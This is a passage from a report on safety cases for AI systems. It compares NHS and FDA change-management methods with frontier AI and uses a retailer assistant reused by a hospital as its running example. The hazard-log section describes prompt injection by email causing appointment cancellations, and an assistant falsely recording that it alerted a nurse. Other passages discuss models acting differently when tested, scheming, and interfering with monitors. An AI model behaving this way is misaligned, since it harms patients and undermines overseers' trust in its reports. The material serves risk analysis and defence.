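| Inability | The model could not find security flaws in code | Stands | Email and customer records don't help it read code |
| Inability | The model could not carry out a fraud | Repeat with the tools | It may have lacked only a way to reach victims |
| Safeguards | The filter blocks harmful chat replies | Stands | The filter and its task are the same |
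| Safeguards | The model refuses harmful requests | Repeat, adding attacks by email | Tool instructions change what the model reads, and strangers can now write to it |
| Setting | Shoppers ask about orders and returns | Stands | The shoppers and the website are the same |
| Setting | Staff can put mistakes right | Void | Nobody can recall an email that gave one customer's address to another |

The result on security flaws is still valid, but it is no longer enough to support the claim that the model cannot break into a computer system. With an email account, the model might trick an employee into revealing a password, which requires no skill with code. The team therefore has to check each step of the reasoning as well as each piece of evidence.

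Suppose the developer repeats the fraud test with the tools, and the model persuades 6 of 20 volunteers to send their bank details. The inability claim about fraud is now false, so the developer must replace it with a safeguards argument. The developer limits the assistant to emailing addresses on existing orders and requires an employee to approve every message that mentions payment. Approving messages adds work for the employees who correct the assistant's mistakes, so the developer must check that they have time for both.

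Because of the analysis, the developer did not have to regenerate half of the evidence. But the analysis could not identify the risk that the assistant might leak customers' data, because version 1 had no access to such data and the original case contained no claim about it. The team also has to look for new hazards, as DCB0129 requires of a manufacturer that modifies its product.

Tracing saves much less work when the hospital adopts the assistant. The users are now patients instead of shoppers, and a wrong answer may injure someone. Every claim about the setting is therefore in doubt, and the hospital would be close to writing a new safety case.

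The method depends on somebody having recorded the links, such as the one between the American medical centre's drug dictionary and its carbamazepine alert. It also works less well when the model's weights change, because nearly all the evidence about the model's abilities and behaviour depends on them. After fine-tuning, the team has to mark most of the boxes, but it can still keep the evidence about permissions, staff procedures and users, and judge which tests to repeat first.

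### Dividing the case into modules

A modular safety case has a separate argument for each component, and contracts link these arguments. A contract states what a component guarantees and the conditions under which the guarantee holds. If a company replaces a component with one that meets the same contract, it can leave the other arguments unchanged.

*Analysing Ultra-Wide Band Positioning for Geofencing in a Safety Assurance Context* (Hodge, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) applies this approach to driverless vehicles that carry goods around a factory. In one of its sample contracts, a pressure sensor gives readings accurate to 0.1%, with 99% confidence, as long as the temperature is above −20°C. The factory could replace the sensor with any other that meets this contract. But if someone moved the sensor into a freezer at −25°C, the guarantee would no longer hold, and the factory would have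 to reopen every claim that relied on its readings.

Identifying all the conditions that a contract needs is hard. The researchers tested a commercial radio system that locates a vehicle so that a controller can stop it before it enters a danger zone. The system's readings are reportedly accurate to within 30 cm 98% of the time, so the researchers set the stopping line 30 cm further back. About one reading in 50 would still have a larger error. The vehicle's speed and the timing of its radio signals could also affect whether it stops in time, so they set out to test both.

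Earlier research had also found the radio system less accurate when objects were in the way. The contract therefore needs a condition about obstructions, and a worker who rearranges some shelves could violate that condition without touching the vehicle or the radio system.

Hodge and colleagues say that suppliers can provide assurance for their own components but know too little about a particular factory to vouch for its safety. The company that combines the components has to vouch for the factory, much as a hospital has to write its own safety case for software it buys.

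Some parts of the retailer's system would suit this approach. For example, if the assistant's database account has read-only access to payment records, the database will reject any command to change them, whatever the model outputs. An engineer can check the account's permissions in a few minutes, and the guarantee still holds however much the model is fine-tuned.

A contract for the model itself is much harder to write. It might guarantee that the model refuses 99% of a certain type of harmful request, but nobody can list all the conditions that rate depends on. Fine-tuning on school maths can weaken refusals, and a new instruction about answer length can affect code quality. The developer could write a contract that covers only one version of the model with one system prompt and one set of tools, but almost every change would break it.

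The modules are not independent of each other either. In February 2026, MHRA, the medical devices regulator, held a workshop on changes to AI devices. According to its report, *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop*, participants noted that a product built on a language model has several layers, including the model, the workflow around it, the information it receives and its settings, and that a change in one can indirectly affect others. They also warned that when one AI model checks another's output, both may have the same blind spots. A safety case that multiplied their failure rates together would then greatly underestimate the risk.

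A model with tools may also be able to interfere with other modules. For example, a model that can run code might be able to change the settings of the program that monitors it, whereas a pressure sensor cannot change the factory's thermostat. The contracts between the modules would have to rule out such interference.

A developer can reduce these problems by relying more on permissions and other simple components, and less on claims about the model's behaviour. However, this makes the product less useful. Read-only access to orders would make the retailer's assistant safer, but it could no longer change an order for a customer. There also seems to be no published modular safety case for a general-purpose model to show how well the approach works in practice.

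### Measuring whether a claim still holds

Change impact analysis begins when somebody reports a change, but safety performance indicators measure how the system behaves in use, so they can reveal problems that nobody has reported.

*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) defines an indicator as a metric with a threshold over a stated exposure, which may be a period of time or a number of events. Each indicator belongs to a particular claim or assumption in the safety case. UL 4600, an American safety standard for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products, also uses indicators to check whether a safety case's claims hold after release.

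Suppose the retailer's safety case claims that no more than 1 in 1,000 of the assistant's emails contains another customer's details. Each month, staff check a random sample of 5,000 emails.

| Part of the indicator | In this example |
|---|---|
| Claim | No more than 1 in 1,000 emails contains another customer's details |
| Metric | Number of such emails in the sample |
| Exposure | 5,000 emails a month |
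| Threshold | More than 10 reopens the claim |

If the true rate is exactly 1 in 1,000, the sample will contain five such emails on average. Chance alone will push the number above 10, causing a false alarm, only about once in 70 months. If the rate rises to 3 in 1,000, the average will be 15, and the indicator will exceed its threshold in almost nine months out of ten. But if the rate only doubles, the indicator will exceed its threshold in about four months out of ten, so the retailer may not notice for some time. A lower threshold would reveal the problem sooner but cause more false alarms.

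The indicator cannot show why the claim failed. The developer may have updated the model, or a programmer may have mixed up two columns in the database. The retailer still has to investigate and trace which other claims are affected.

### How small relaxations add up

Denney and Pai, who work at NASA's Ames Research Center, are mainly concerned with practical drift. This happens when people gradually relax safety measures to get more work done, see no accidents, and conclude that the system is as safe as before.

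Their example is an aircraft that steers itself along a runway, using a neural network to estimate its position from camera images. One safeguard is supposed to switch the network off when its estimates become unreliable. The safeguard worked in 24 of 32 tests (75%). They set the threshold for the safeguard's indicator at two failures in 10 taxi operations.

Suppose the operator then lets the aircraft stray further before the safeguard acts, so that planes can clear the runway sooner. In the next 10 operations, the safeguard fails four times by the original definition. The researchers combine the old and new results:

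(24 + 6) successes ÷ (32 + 10) trials = 71%

They also raise their estimate of how often the runway markings are obscured, from 5% to 6.7%. The estimated chance that the aircraft runs off the side of the runway rises from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000, an increase of about 49%. But the risk stays in the "low" category of their five-by-five matrix, so a team that looked only at the category would see no change. A risk can also increase without changing category in the NHS matrix.

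If the operator then also delays the emergency brakes, the chance rises to about 24 in 100,000. That is 15 times the original figure and above the approved limit, even if no aircraft has left the runway yet.

Denney and Pai insist that the operator must keep counting failures by the original definition after relaxing the safeguard. If the operator changed the definition to match the new practice, the indicator would show no problem. AI developers could make a similar mistake if they allowed a model to give riskier answers and then stopped counting those answers as harmful.

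The numbers in the runway example are illustrative, but they show how unreliable a small sample can be. If the safeguard kept failing at the rate found in testing, one time in four, an operator would still see three or more failures in almost half of all batches of 10. Busy staff will soon ignore an indicator that raises so many false alarms, as drivers ignored the train buzzer that sounded too often.

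### Why indicators reveal little about rare disasters

An indicator works best for events that are common enough to count. In the runway example, the limit is one accident per million taxi operations. By a standard statistical rule, an operator would need about three million operations without an accident to be 95% confident of meeting it. At 1,000 operations a day, this would take more than eight years, and any significant software change in that time would make the earlier results less relevant.

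The problem is much worse for catastrophes. The limit in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues is one in ten million per year. Showing from experience alone that a model meets it would take about 30 million years without a disaster.

Engineers therefore count the smaller failures that could lead to an accident, and use a risk model to estimate the chance of the accident. Denney and Pai do this with their safeguard. They acknowledge that people may reasonably doubt calculations about rare events, and suggest relying more on whether the risk has risen or fallen than on its exact level. But the calculation can be badly wrong if the risk model leaves out a way the accident could happen. This is a serious problem for frontier AI, where nobody has a complete list of the ways an AI model could cause a catastrophe.

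Deliberate misuse is especially hard to measure. The number of harmful requests a filter blocks does not include the ones it misses. A fall in that number might mean that attackers have given up or found a way past the filter.

It is easier to measure whether the safeguards are running. An indicator comparing the number of conversations with the number that Anthropic's classifiers had checked could have revealed within a day that the classifiers were not running on contractors' conversations, if it counted those conversations. It could not have shown how well the classifiers worked.

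Indicators can also cover the people who supervise an AI system. Participants at the MHRA workshop discussed NHS Safe Summarisation, a product that uses a language model to summarise patient records for clinicians. They worried that clinicians would check the summaries less carefully as they came to trust the tool, and suggested monitoring how long clinicians spend on each review and how often they give feedback. A fall in either might mean that clinicians are checking less carefully, but shorter reviews might also mean that they have become quicker with practice.

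### Agreeing changes before they happen

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the maker of an AI medical device include a predetermined change control plan in its application to sell the device. AHA's *FDA finalizes recommendations simplifying approval process for medical devices that use AI* gives the three parts of a plan:

- the changes the maker intends to make
- how it will develop, test and introduce them
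- an assessment of their effects

The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The maker can then introduce the changes it covers without applying again each time.

Suppose a company sells a tool that sorts photographs of moles by how urgently a specialist should see them. The company's plan allows it to retrain the tool every three months on new photographs from the same type of camera. Before each release, the company must test the retrained tool on a fixed set of photographs with known diagnoses. The tool must recognise at least 95% of the melanomas overall, and at least 93% in each skin-tone group. If the new version fails, the company keeps the old one in use. The plan does not cover use on children or with a different type of camera.

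The company should compare every version with a fixed standard. If the plan instead allowed each version to be one percentage point worse than the last, eight updates in two years could all pass and still reduce the detection rate from 97% to 89%.

The FDA published final guidance on these plans in December 2024 (Ropes & Gray, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans*, 2024). It issued the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025. The guidance also covers labelling and quality systems, and includes a flowchart to help makers decide which changes still need a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

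Because the regulator agrees to the limits beforehand, the maker cannot quietly relax them when an update falls short. AI developers that write and revise their own thresholds have more freedom to do so. But a plan can miss problems its authors didn't predict. If OpenAI had written one for GPT-4o with its usual tests, the sycophantic update would probably have passed, because none of those tests measured sycophancy.

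There seems to be no published evidence on whether devices with plans are safer than other devices, or whether patients get improvements sooner, so the main argument for the plans is that they make sense in principle.

### What could a British plan cover?

The UK has not yet written these plans into its medical device regulations, although MHRA supports them and has published guiding principles with the FDA and Health Canada. One principle is that a plan must be "focused and bounded", so a maker cannot ask for open-ended permission to improve its product. MHRA published draft regulations for medical devices on 8 May 2026, according to Hill Dickinson's *Update to the medical devices regulatory regime* (2026). Medilink South West's *Draft Medical Devices (amendment) Regulations 2026* (2026) advises makers to check whether their processes for changing software could support a plan.

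The workshop in February gives the best picture of where the limits might be. Its conclusions are the participants' views, not MHRA policy.

| Change | Participants' view |
|---|---|
| Small changes to prompts or workflow | Could fit in a plan, with documentation and limits on performance |
| Retraining to correct poor results for an under-represented group | Support in principle, if the purpose and performance limits stay the same |
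| New documents for the model to consult | Potentially valuable, but probably needs structured evaluation |
| New version of the underlying general-purpose model | Probably outside a plan in most cases |
| Use on children as well as adults | Probably needs reassessment |
| Any change that raises the device's risk class | Outside a plan |
| Any change that the maker cannot adequately monitor | Should not be in a plan |

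The view on new versions of the underlying model matters most for products built on frontier models. The maker of a summarisation tool may depend on another company's model, and that company may retire the old version before the maker has finished testing the new one. If the new version falls outside the plan, the maker needs a new assessment for a change it did not choose. Participants also noted that the underlying model can change in ways the maker cannot clearly see.

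Testing a new version is also difficult, because a language model may give different answers to the same question. The maker has to run enough trials to allow for this variation and measure how often summaries invent facts, omit important ones or emphasise the wrong ones, rather than just check that a new summary matches the old one.

Even a fixed set of test cases can become outdated. Eye2Gene, another product at the workshop, analyses retinal scans to help identify inherited eye diseases. As its makers add more genes, the original test cases will represent less of what it does. But if they change the test cases, they can no longer compare the new version directly with the old one. They could run both versions on both sets for a while, but collecting enough cases takes time because these diseases are rare.

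Participants agreed that small updates can add up to a significant change. They wanted makers to state in each plan how they would track the total change, when it would require a reassessment, and when they would restore an earlier version. A hospital may be unable to return to working without AI if it has changed its staffing and routines since adopting the tool.

A plan covers changes to the product. MHRA reports that if a hospital connects the device to a new record system or gives it to different staff, the effects probably have to be handled through monitoring or the hospital's own procedures. The DCB standards put strong duties on hospitals, while the medical device regulations have a different emphasis, and participants said it was sometimes unclear who was responsible for keeping a service running safely.

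### The National Commission's recommendations

The MHRA set up the independent National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025. It gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people and published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026.

HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports the Commission's view that the current rules suit products that change little and that a regulator can assess at one point in time. The Commission expects that as devices become more adaptive, identifying and checking every change before sale will become impractical. It wants the MHRA to provide clear ways to manage and authorise changes in advance, which is the purpose of a predetermined change control plan.

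The Commission also recommended continuous monitoring throughout a device's working life, and it proposed staged authorisation. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares staged authorisation to the L-plates that learner drivers display in Britain. Hospitals would first use a new model under close supervision, and the maker would get fuller authorisation only after the model had performed safely.

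Other recommendations deal with responsibility. Contracts between makers and healthcare providers should state which risk controls each side will maintain, makers should report on performance more regularly, and MHRA should be able to fine those that break the law. ai@cam (2026), the University of Cambridge's AI programme, explains that the Commission looked beyond the model because a hospital with a safe model still has to consider whether its own staff are using it safely for their particular purpose. A deployer's safety case is meant to establish that they are.

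The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, in MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026). Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) lists the next steps:

- draft MHRA guidance on managing changes to AI devices by December 2026
- a consultation in 2027 on which AI products count as medical devices and how to classify them
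- a full timetable for all 44 recommendations by spring 2027

MHRA also opened applications for the third phase of AI Airlock, a programme in which companies and regulators test new approaches together. The Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026) says this phase will focus on monitoring devices after release.

None of this has yet changed what a maker or a hospital must do. The government has promised only to explore the options for staged authorisation (Robinson, 2026, *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation*). Continuous monitoring would also need staff. Jennifer Dixon, chief executive of the Health Foundation, which carried out research for the Commission, said the real test would be whether the NHS had the capacity, skills and systems to do it. Many hospitals probably do not have them, since trusts have an average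 of 1.3 full-time CSOs each.

The reforms may also not cover many AI tools, because they mainly concern medical devices. HTN notes that under MHRA guidance, some voice tools that only transcribe conversations, summarise them or draft letters for a clinician to review are not medical devices. For these tools, the DCB standards may remain the main safety rules on updates.

### Comparing the methods

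Nobody seems to have compared the costs of the four methods on the same system, so the entries for cost and speed in this table are rough judgements.

| Method | Main cost | Speed after a change | Works best for | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change impact analysis | Recording the links, and expert time for each change | Hours or days, plus any new tests | Deliberate changes, such as a new tool | Changes nobody reports, assumptions nobody recorded, new hazards |
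| Modular safety case | A lot of design and testing at the start | Fast if the contracts still hold | Replacing a simple, well-understood component | Interactions that the contracts leave out |
| Safety performance indicators | Collecting and checking data for as long as the system runs | Minutes to months, depending on how common the event is | Gradual drift, and safeguards that have stopped running | Rare disasters, and problems nobody measures |
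| Predetermined change control plan | Designing the tests and getting the regulator's agreement | Fast for changes in the plan | Regular, predictable updates | Unplanned changes, and changes in how people use the product |

The methods work better together. For example, a hospital pilot that grows ward by ward may never prompt a change impact analysis. Counting users takes almost no effort, and could trigger an analysis when the number passes 50. The analysis would then show which claims relied on the pilot being small.

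A developer with little time should probably start by recording which claims depend on which evidence and assumptions, since it needs this information to write contracts, choose indicators and decide which tests belong in a plan. It could also set up indicators of whether safeguards are switched on early, since these take little work. Modules take more work, and are most worthwhile for components that will stay the same while the model changes.

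All four methods save more time on analysis and paperwork than on testing. If a red team needs three weeks to test each new model version and the developer releases one every week, the evidence will fall behind the releases however well the developer has organised its safety case. The developer would have to release less often, test faster or rely on safeguards that don't depend on the model's version.

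## Would the health IT model work for frontier AI?

A hospital could use most of the health IT model for an AI assistant today, and NHS guidance already tells it to. A frontier developer could use the parts that record what a system consists of, what might go wrong and who is dealing with it. The developer would have more trouble with the parts that depend on estimating how likely a harm is, or on every customer writing its own safety case.

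### How frontier models differ from hospital software

A prescribing system has a fixed list of functions, and a team looking for hazards can ask what would happen if each one failed. A frontier model has no such list, because the same version may draft a will, debug a program and answer a question about a rash. The developer can list the harms it fears most, but will miss some that come from uses nobody expected.

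Some of the harms feared from frontier AI have also never happened, so developers have no past cases from which to estimate how likely they are. A health IT manufacturer can use incident reports from similar products to estimate how often doctors will choose the wrong drug. But as far as anyone knows, no AI model has helped to start an epidemic.

The NHS process covers misuse, but mostly accidental misuse by busy people. If a warning stops them, they seldom look for another way to do the same thing. Someone attacking an AI model will keep looking for a way past its safeguards, and may publish whatever works.

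Unlike ordinary software, a language model may recognise that it is being tested, perhaps from the test's artificial wording, and behave better than it otherwise would. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1%, and suggest that a developer might accept the remainder as residual risk. But the risk is that low only if the model behaves in use as it did in the tests.

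Frontier developers also have far more customers than a maker of hospital software, and most of those customers have no safety staff. Finally, a developer that runs a model on its own servers can change it without telling customers. But it can also find out which version each customer is using and withdraw a bad version within about a day, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

### Six features of the model

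| Feature | At the developer | At its customers | Would it work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on one configuration | Names the weights, system prompt, tools, effort settings and safeguards | Names the model version and the customer's own prompt, data and permissions | Yes, if the developer offers fixed versions |
| Maintained hazard log | One log that continues from model to model | A log of local hazards | Yes, with gaps |
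| Effort in proportion to the change | A minimum set of tests for every change, and more if the results shift | The same, with fewer tests | Only with a minimum |
| Separate cases for maker and deployer | Covers the model, and all customers who write no case | Needed where mistakes could be serious | For some customers |
| Named person who approves | One person signs, with advice from specialists | Someone qualified in the customer's field | Better for customers than for the developer |
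| Incidents fed back into the argument | Looks for failures across all customers | Report failures and check their own case | For common harms |

A developer cannot write a report on every configuration. If it offers three models, four effort settings and ten tools that customers can switch on or off, there are 3 × 4 × 2¹⁰ = 12,288 combinations before customers add their own prompts. To support an inability argument, the developer can test each model at the highest effort with every tool switched on. Claims about good behaviour may fail at lower effort, so it would have to test those on a sample of combinations.

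The customer has a simpler problem. A hospital's report covers one version, so the hospital needs that version to stay the same until it has assessed the next one.

The hazard log is probably the most useful feature to copy. Feakins and colleagues think AI developers are well placed to keep one because they publish test results and system cards. But a system card mostly describes one model around the time of its release. In a hazard log, each problem is assigned to someone and stays open until that person deals with it, even if the company replaces the model. An open entry for sycophancy in April 2025 might have led someone at OpenAI to ask for a test before the GPT-4o update.

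A log also helps with deciding what counts as a hazard. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal, which leads a model to pursue something its developer did not intend, counts only when it could cause billions of dollars of damage. Under the NHS approach, staff would log it however much damage it could cause and rate its severity separately. The log would be longer, but they could deal with the most severe entries first.

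Matching effort to the size of a change is risky for AI, because a small change can have large effects. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026), which draws on trials of seven AI health products, concludes that the technical type of a change does not show how significant it is. The same retraining or prompt edit may matter in one product and not in another. A developer should therefore run a minimum set of automated tests after every change that could affect the model's behaviour, and use the results to decide whether the change needs slower work such as red-teaming.

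Separate safety cases for the developer and the deployer are the hardest feature to transfer. Most NHS deployments lack a deployer's safety case even though hospitals employ CSOs, so a hairdresser who uses a chatbot to take bookings will not write one. It would make more sense to require deployers' safety cases only from organisations such as hospitals, banks and power companies, and have the developer's safety case cover everyone else. The developer would also have to keep responsibility for the worst harms, such as help with a biological weapon, because a deployer like the hairdresser can do little to prevent them.

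In the prescribing example, nothing prevented a hospital from installing the update without reading the report. A maker of hospital software often cannot stop careless customers from doing this, but an AI developer that runs the model itself could refuse to switch on email access until a named person at the hospital had confirmed that the necessary controls were in place. Some people would click "confirm" without checking, but there would at least be a record of who confirmed.

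A named approver works best where one profession understands most of the hazards, as clinicians do in a hospital. A frontier model's hazards span biology, computer security, fraud and medicine, and nobody is expert in all of these, so the approver would have to rely on specialists. A hospital also weighs the risks to patients against the benefits to them, while a developer's chief executive may be accepting a risk to people who have never used the product. Feakins and colleagues say that regulators, users and developers all need to decide how much residual risk to tolerate. For the most severe risks, this is a good argument for requiring approval from someone outside the company.

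Using incidents to update the safety case may work better for AI than it does in the NHS, at least for common failures. A developer can search huge numbers of conversations, where customers' privacy terms allow it, and a failure at one customer can lead to a correction for all of them. The developer still needs reports from people who can recognise a mistake. Workshop participants in MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* doubted that members of the public would notice when a health product went beyond its purpose, and suggested that clinicians could act as "smoke detectors". For catastrophes, the developer has to learn from near misses, because waiting for the first incident is unacceptable.

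### Three entries in the hospital's hazard log

Suppose the hospital in the running example writes a hazard log for the assistant it took over from the retailer. The assistant answers patients' messages, and can read email and change appointments. The table shows three hazards from the log, one per column. For each hazard, the hospital has added an owner, a review trigger and evidence, which don't have separate columns in the NHS template.

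| | Hazard 1 | Hazard 2 | Hazard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hazard** | Assistant reassures a patient who needs urgent care | Outsider's email makes the assistant cancel appointments | Assistant records that it alerted a nurse when it did not |
| **Possible harm** | A patient having a heart attack stays at home | Cancer patients miss treatment | A very ill patient waits for a call that never comes |
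| **Cause** | Model misjudges the symptoms | Model obeys instructions hidden in the email | Model learned in training to make tasks look finished |
| **Severity** | Major | Catastrophic, as one attack could affect many patients | Major |
| **Likelihood** | Low | Very low or low | Unknown |
| **Initial rating** | 3 | 3 or 4 | Anything from 2 to 5 |
| **New control** | A simple program sends any message that mentions listed symptoms straight to a nurse | Patients must log in to cancel, and can cancel only their own appointments | A simple program compares the assistant's record with the messaging system's every five minutes, and rings the nurses' desk if they differ |
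| **Residual risk** | Major, very low: 2 | Major, very low: 2 | Major, very low: 2 |
| **Owner** | Emergency medicine consultant | Head of IT security | Chief nurse |
| **Evidence** | Assistant missed 6 of 2,000 urgent test messages before the control, and 1 after | 3 of 200 attack emails worked before the control, and none after | Staff staged 500 missing alerts, and the desk rang every time |
| **Review trigger** | New model version or prompt; more than 4 misses when staff repeat the test each month | New tool or permission; change to the login system; any cancellation without a login | Change to either record; any missing alert |

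The hospital can reasonably estimate the likelihood of hazard 1. Say it receives 40,000 messages a month, of which 400 are urgent. At the original rate of 6 misses in 2,000, the assistant would miss about 14 urgent messages a year. If one in 50 of those patients came to serious harm as a result, that would be one patient every three and a half years. The one in 50 is a guess, but doctors could improve it because they know something about the effects of delayed care. Repeating the test every month also gives the hospital a chance of detecting an unannounced change to the model.

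For hazard 2, the likelihood is mostly guesswork. About 1.5% of attack emails worked in the tests, but the tests didn't measure how many emails an attacker would send. If each attempt had the same independent chance, someone who sent 200 would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. So the likelihood depends mainly on whether anyone wants to attack, which the hospital has no way to measure. Yet this guess determines whether the hospital can accept the risk. In the NHS matrix, a catastrophic hazard scores 3 if its likelihood is very low, which the hospital may be able to accept, and 4 if its likelihood is low, which is unacceptable.

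The new control makes the rating depend less on the guessed likelihood. An attacker now needs a separate login for each patient, so a single email can no longer affect dozens of people. This lowers the severity from catastrophic to major, and the rating would be 3 even if the likelihood were medium.

For hazard 3, the developer might report that the model made no false records in 5,000 test tasks. Normally, this would give the hospital 95% confidence that the true rate was below about 0.06%. But if the model can recognise a test, the result may be weak evidence of what happens on a ward. The comparison program avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the model's honesty.

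In all three entries, filling in the log led the hospital to a control that still works if the model changes. It also gave someone a reason to look again when a relevant part of the system changes. Neither benefit depends on an accurate estimate of likelihood.

The developer's own log would be harder to fill in. The top category on the NHS severity scale is several deaths, so a hazard that could kill seven people gets the same severity rating as one that could kill seven million. Adding more categories would not solve the problem. Feakins and colleagues point out that if there is any chance of an existential catastrophe, the severity appears to be infinite. Multiplying even a tiny likelihood by an infinite severity gives an infinite risk, which would rule out every frontier model. They suggest reducing risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", a British rule under which a company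 may stop when further measures would cost grossly more than they were worth. But if a harm were infinitely bad, no cost of preventing it would be too high under that rule.

AI developers may do better to choose safeguards based on how bad the harm could be and what the model can do, without first estimating how likely the harm is. Their capability thresholds already work roughly like this. Feakins and colleagues compare these thresholds to the safety integrity levels that engineers use to specify how much a safety measure must reduce a risk. Industry standards usually set the requirements for those levels, but AI developers write the requirements for their own thresholds.

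### What happens when an NHS product gets a new model?

The NHS already applies its safety standards to products built on large language models. The most common are probably ambient scribes, which transcribe a consultation and draft a clinical note or letter.

Simple scribes fall outside the medical device rules, but MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) classes a scribe that orders tests without a clinician's approval as a device. According to the Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*, excluding simple scribes departs from earlier NHS guidance, which required suppliers to register their scribes as low-risk medical devices to join an approved list.

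NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells an organisation to assign a CSO, write a DCB0160 safety case and hazard log, and ask for the supplier's safety case report. The organisation should also collect data on the scribe's performance independently of the supplier. NHS England plans to provide example hazard logs and safety cases in 2026 and 2027.

The guidance doesn't seem to set out a procedure for when the supplier replaces the underlying model. It tells organisations to review any change in functionality that might make the scribe a medical device. NHS England and MHRA go a bit further in a letter to trusts, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026). They say contracts should give trusts the right to monitor performance and manage changes in functionality, "including at AI model update milestones". The supplier must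 still reassess its product under DCB0129.

This leaves a gap, because a new model can do the same job but make different mistakes. Suppose the old model sometimes left out a patient's allergy, and the new one rarely does but sometimes invents an allergy. The scribe's functions are the same and it is still not a medical device, so a review of functionality would find nothing, even though the hospital's hazard log would be wrong. The term "update milestones" also suggests that updates come at clear points in time, but a supplier can't always see when another firm's model has changed.

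The national list of scribe suppliers doesn't solve this either. A notice on Find a Tender, the government's procurement website, makes suppliers responsible for keeping their documents current. NHS staff make only preliminary checks that the documents are complete.

NHS England has worked out a much more detailed procedure for its own product, Safe Summarisation, which summarises patients' hospital notes. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026) includes NHS England's account of a test that replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Claude Sonnet 4.6:

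1. Compare how the developer designed and trained the two models, including their safety training, how deeply they reason and how they use long documents.
2. Build a version of the product with the new model.
3. Run it on two weeks of synthetic clinical notes.
4. Compare its scores with the old version's, using a statistical test.
5. Ask clinicians for a light-touch review of changes in behaviour and any increase in risk.

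To pass, the new version must not be significantly worse on any measure. NHS England also expected it to be significantly better at including what matters and at keeping to the information in the notes. For one measure, clinicians write questions and a language model answers each one twice, once from the original notes and once from the summary. Software then scores how closely the answers match. If the notes contain an answer and the summary doesn't, the score is zero.

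This is a good example for other customers of AI developers, but the statistical test compares the overall spread of scores, so it is poor at detecting rare errors. With 400 summaries from each model, it would usually miss a change that affected only one summary in 20. The new model could leave out a serious allergy in four summaries, compared with one for the old model, and still pass. Clinicians would have to notice the difference, and a light-touch review might not cover those four. The hospital should count the most dangerous errors separately.

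The procedure is part of a predetermined change control plan. NHS England found that such a plan was feasible, but that automated scores were not enough without clinical judgement. The draft UK regulations would not let NHS England use the plan, because they allow these plans only for devices that an outside body has to approve. NHS England intends to certify Safe Summarisation itself, as a device in the lowest risk class.

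MHRA's trials also show why a hospital needs evidence from real use. In real consultations, a filter in TORTUS, an ambient scribe, reduced the share of text passages with invented content from 2.9% to 1.3%. A separate safeguard against malicious instructions worked well in simulated tests but had no significant effect in practice, because real users were not trying to manipulate the scribe. The safeguard may still be useful, since a single determined attacker could do harm. Tests full of attacks provide little evidence about ordinary use, and vice versa, even after months of use.

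Clinicians are supposed to catch the remaining errors, but they may check less carefully as they come to trust the product. A better model could make this worse if its errors became so rare that clinicians stopped looking for them.

### Do safety cases make anything safer?

Nobody has shown conclusively that safety cases reduce harm. *Safety cases for digital health innovations* (Sujan and Habli, 2021) gives two reasons. Industries mostly use safety cases to prevent rare disasters, and it takes decades to see whether a rare event has become rarer. Companies also write them in very different ways, often without stating what benefit they expect. Even where harm is more common, researchers have not always studied whether safety cases reduce it. The FDA began recommending them for infusion pumps in 2010, after many incidents, but nobody had evaluated the effect on incident rates when Sujan and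 Habli wrote.

Sujan and Habli still think safety cases can work in healthcare. They list five conditions for success from an Australian report: an established way of managing risk, a legal duty to make the case to a regulator, a competent and independent regulator, workforce involvement, and a general duty of care on the operator. Most health systems don't meet these conditions, so they suggest using safety cases first as a tool for improvement, not as a legal requirement. For frontier AI, the EU's rules come closest to meeting the legal and regulatory conditions, but enforcement is still new.

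*What can Safety Cases offer for patient safety?* (Liberati, Martin and colleagues, 2023) is the most detailed study of healthcare's difficulties with safety cases. It followed nine NHS hospital sites that tried to write them for whole areas of care, such as prescribing for newly admitted patients. The study drew on 143 interviews and an analysis of the 13 safety cases that the teams produced.

The teams liked looking for hazards systematically, and found some they had not known about. One participant, who had worked in the hospital for years, was surprised by what colleagues actually did. But the teams found the work slow and difficult. The number of hazards ranged from 5 to 99, and the documents were between 14 and 360 pages long with their appendices. None clearly claimed that the system was safe and supported that claim with a strong argument, and some only listed what the team had done.

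Many of the hazards were also beyond the teams' control. They could redesign a form, but they could not hire more nurses or make two hospitals' computer systems work together. Sometimes the hospital's board could not do so either. Some senior leaders worried about spending money on a risk identified on paper while other problems were already hurting patients. One compared this to councils that wait for a death before they build a road crossing.

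A company that builds a product on someone else's AI model will have a similar problem. It may discover that the model generates false information, but only the developer can retrain the model, and the developer may have reasons not to. A safety case would help only if it reached someone who could act on it.

The study doesn't test the DCB standards directly, because it covered areas of care rather than software and the teams had no regulator to satisfy. AI developers can also afford safety engineers, whereas most of these teams were clinicians learning the method as they went. But the teams had volunteered for a programme meant to help them, and they had training and support, which is more help than an AI developer's ordinary customers will usually have.

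Critics also worry about "paper safety", where a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what everyone has already decided. Feakins and colleagues report a related criticism from Greenblatt, an AI alignment researcher, who thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning they worsen people's judgement. Greenblatt would rather developers focused on collecting evidence.

Someone who has to argue that a model is safe will naturally look for evidence of safety and give less attention to evidence against it. A release deadline makes this worse. If nobody yet knows how to show that a very capable model is safe, requiring a safety case may produce a convincing document with a false conclusion, which would be less useful than an honest estimate of, say, a 5% chance of disaster.

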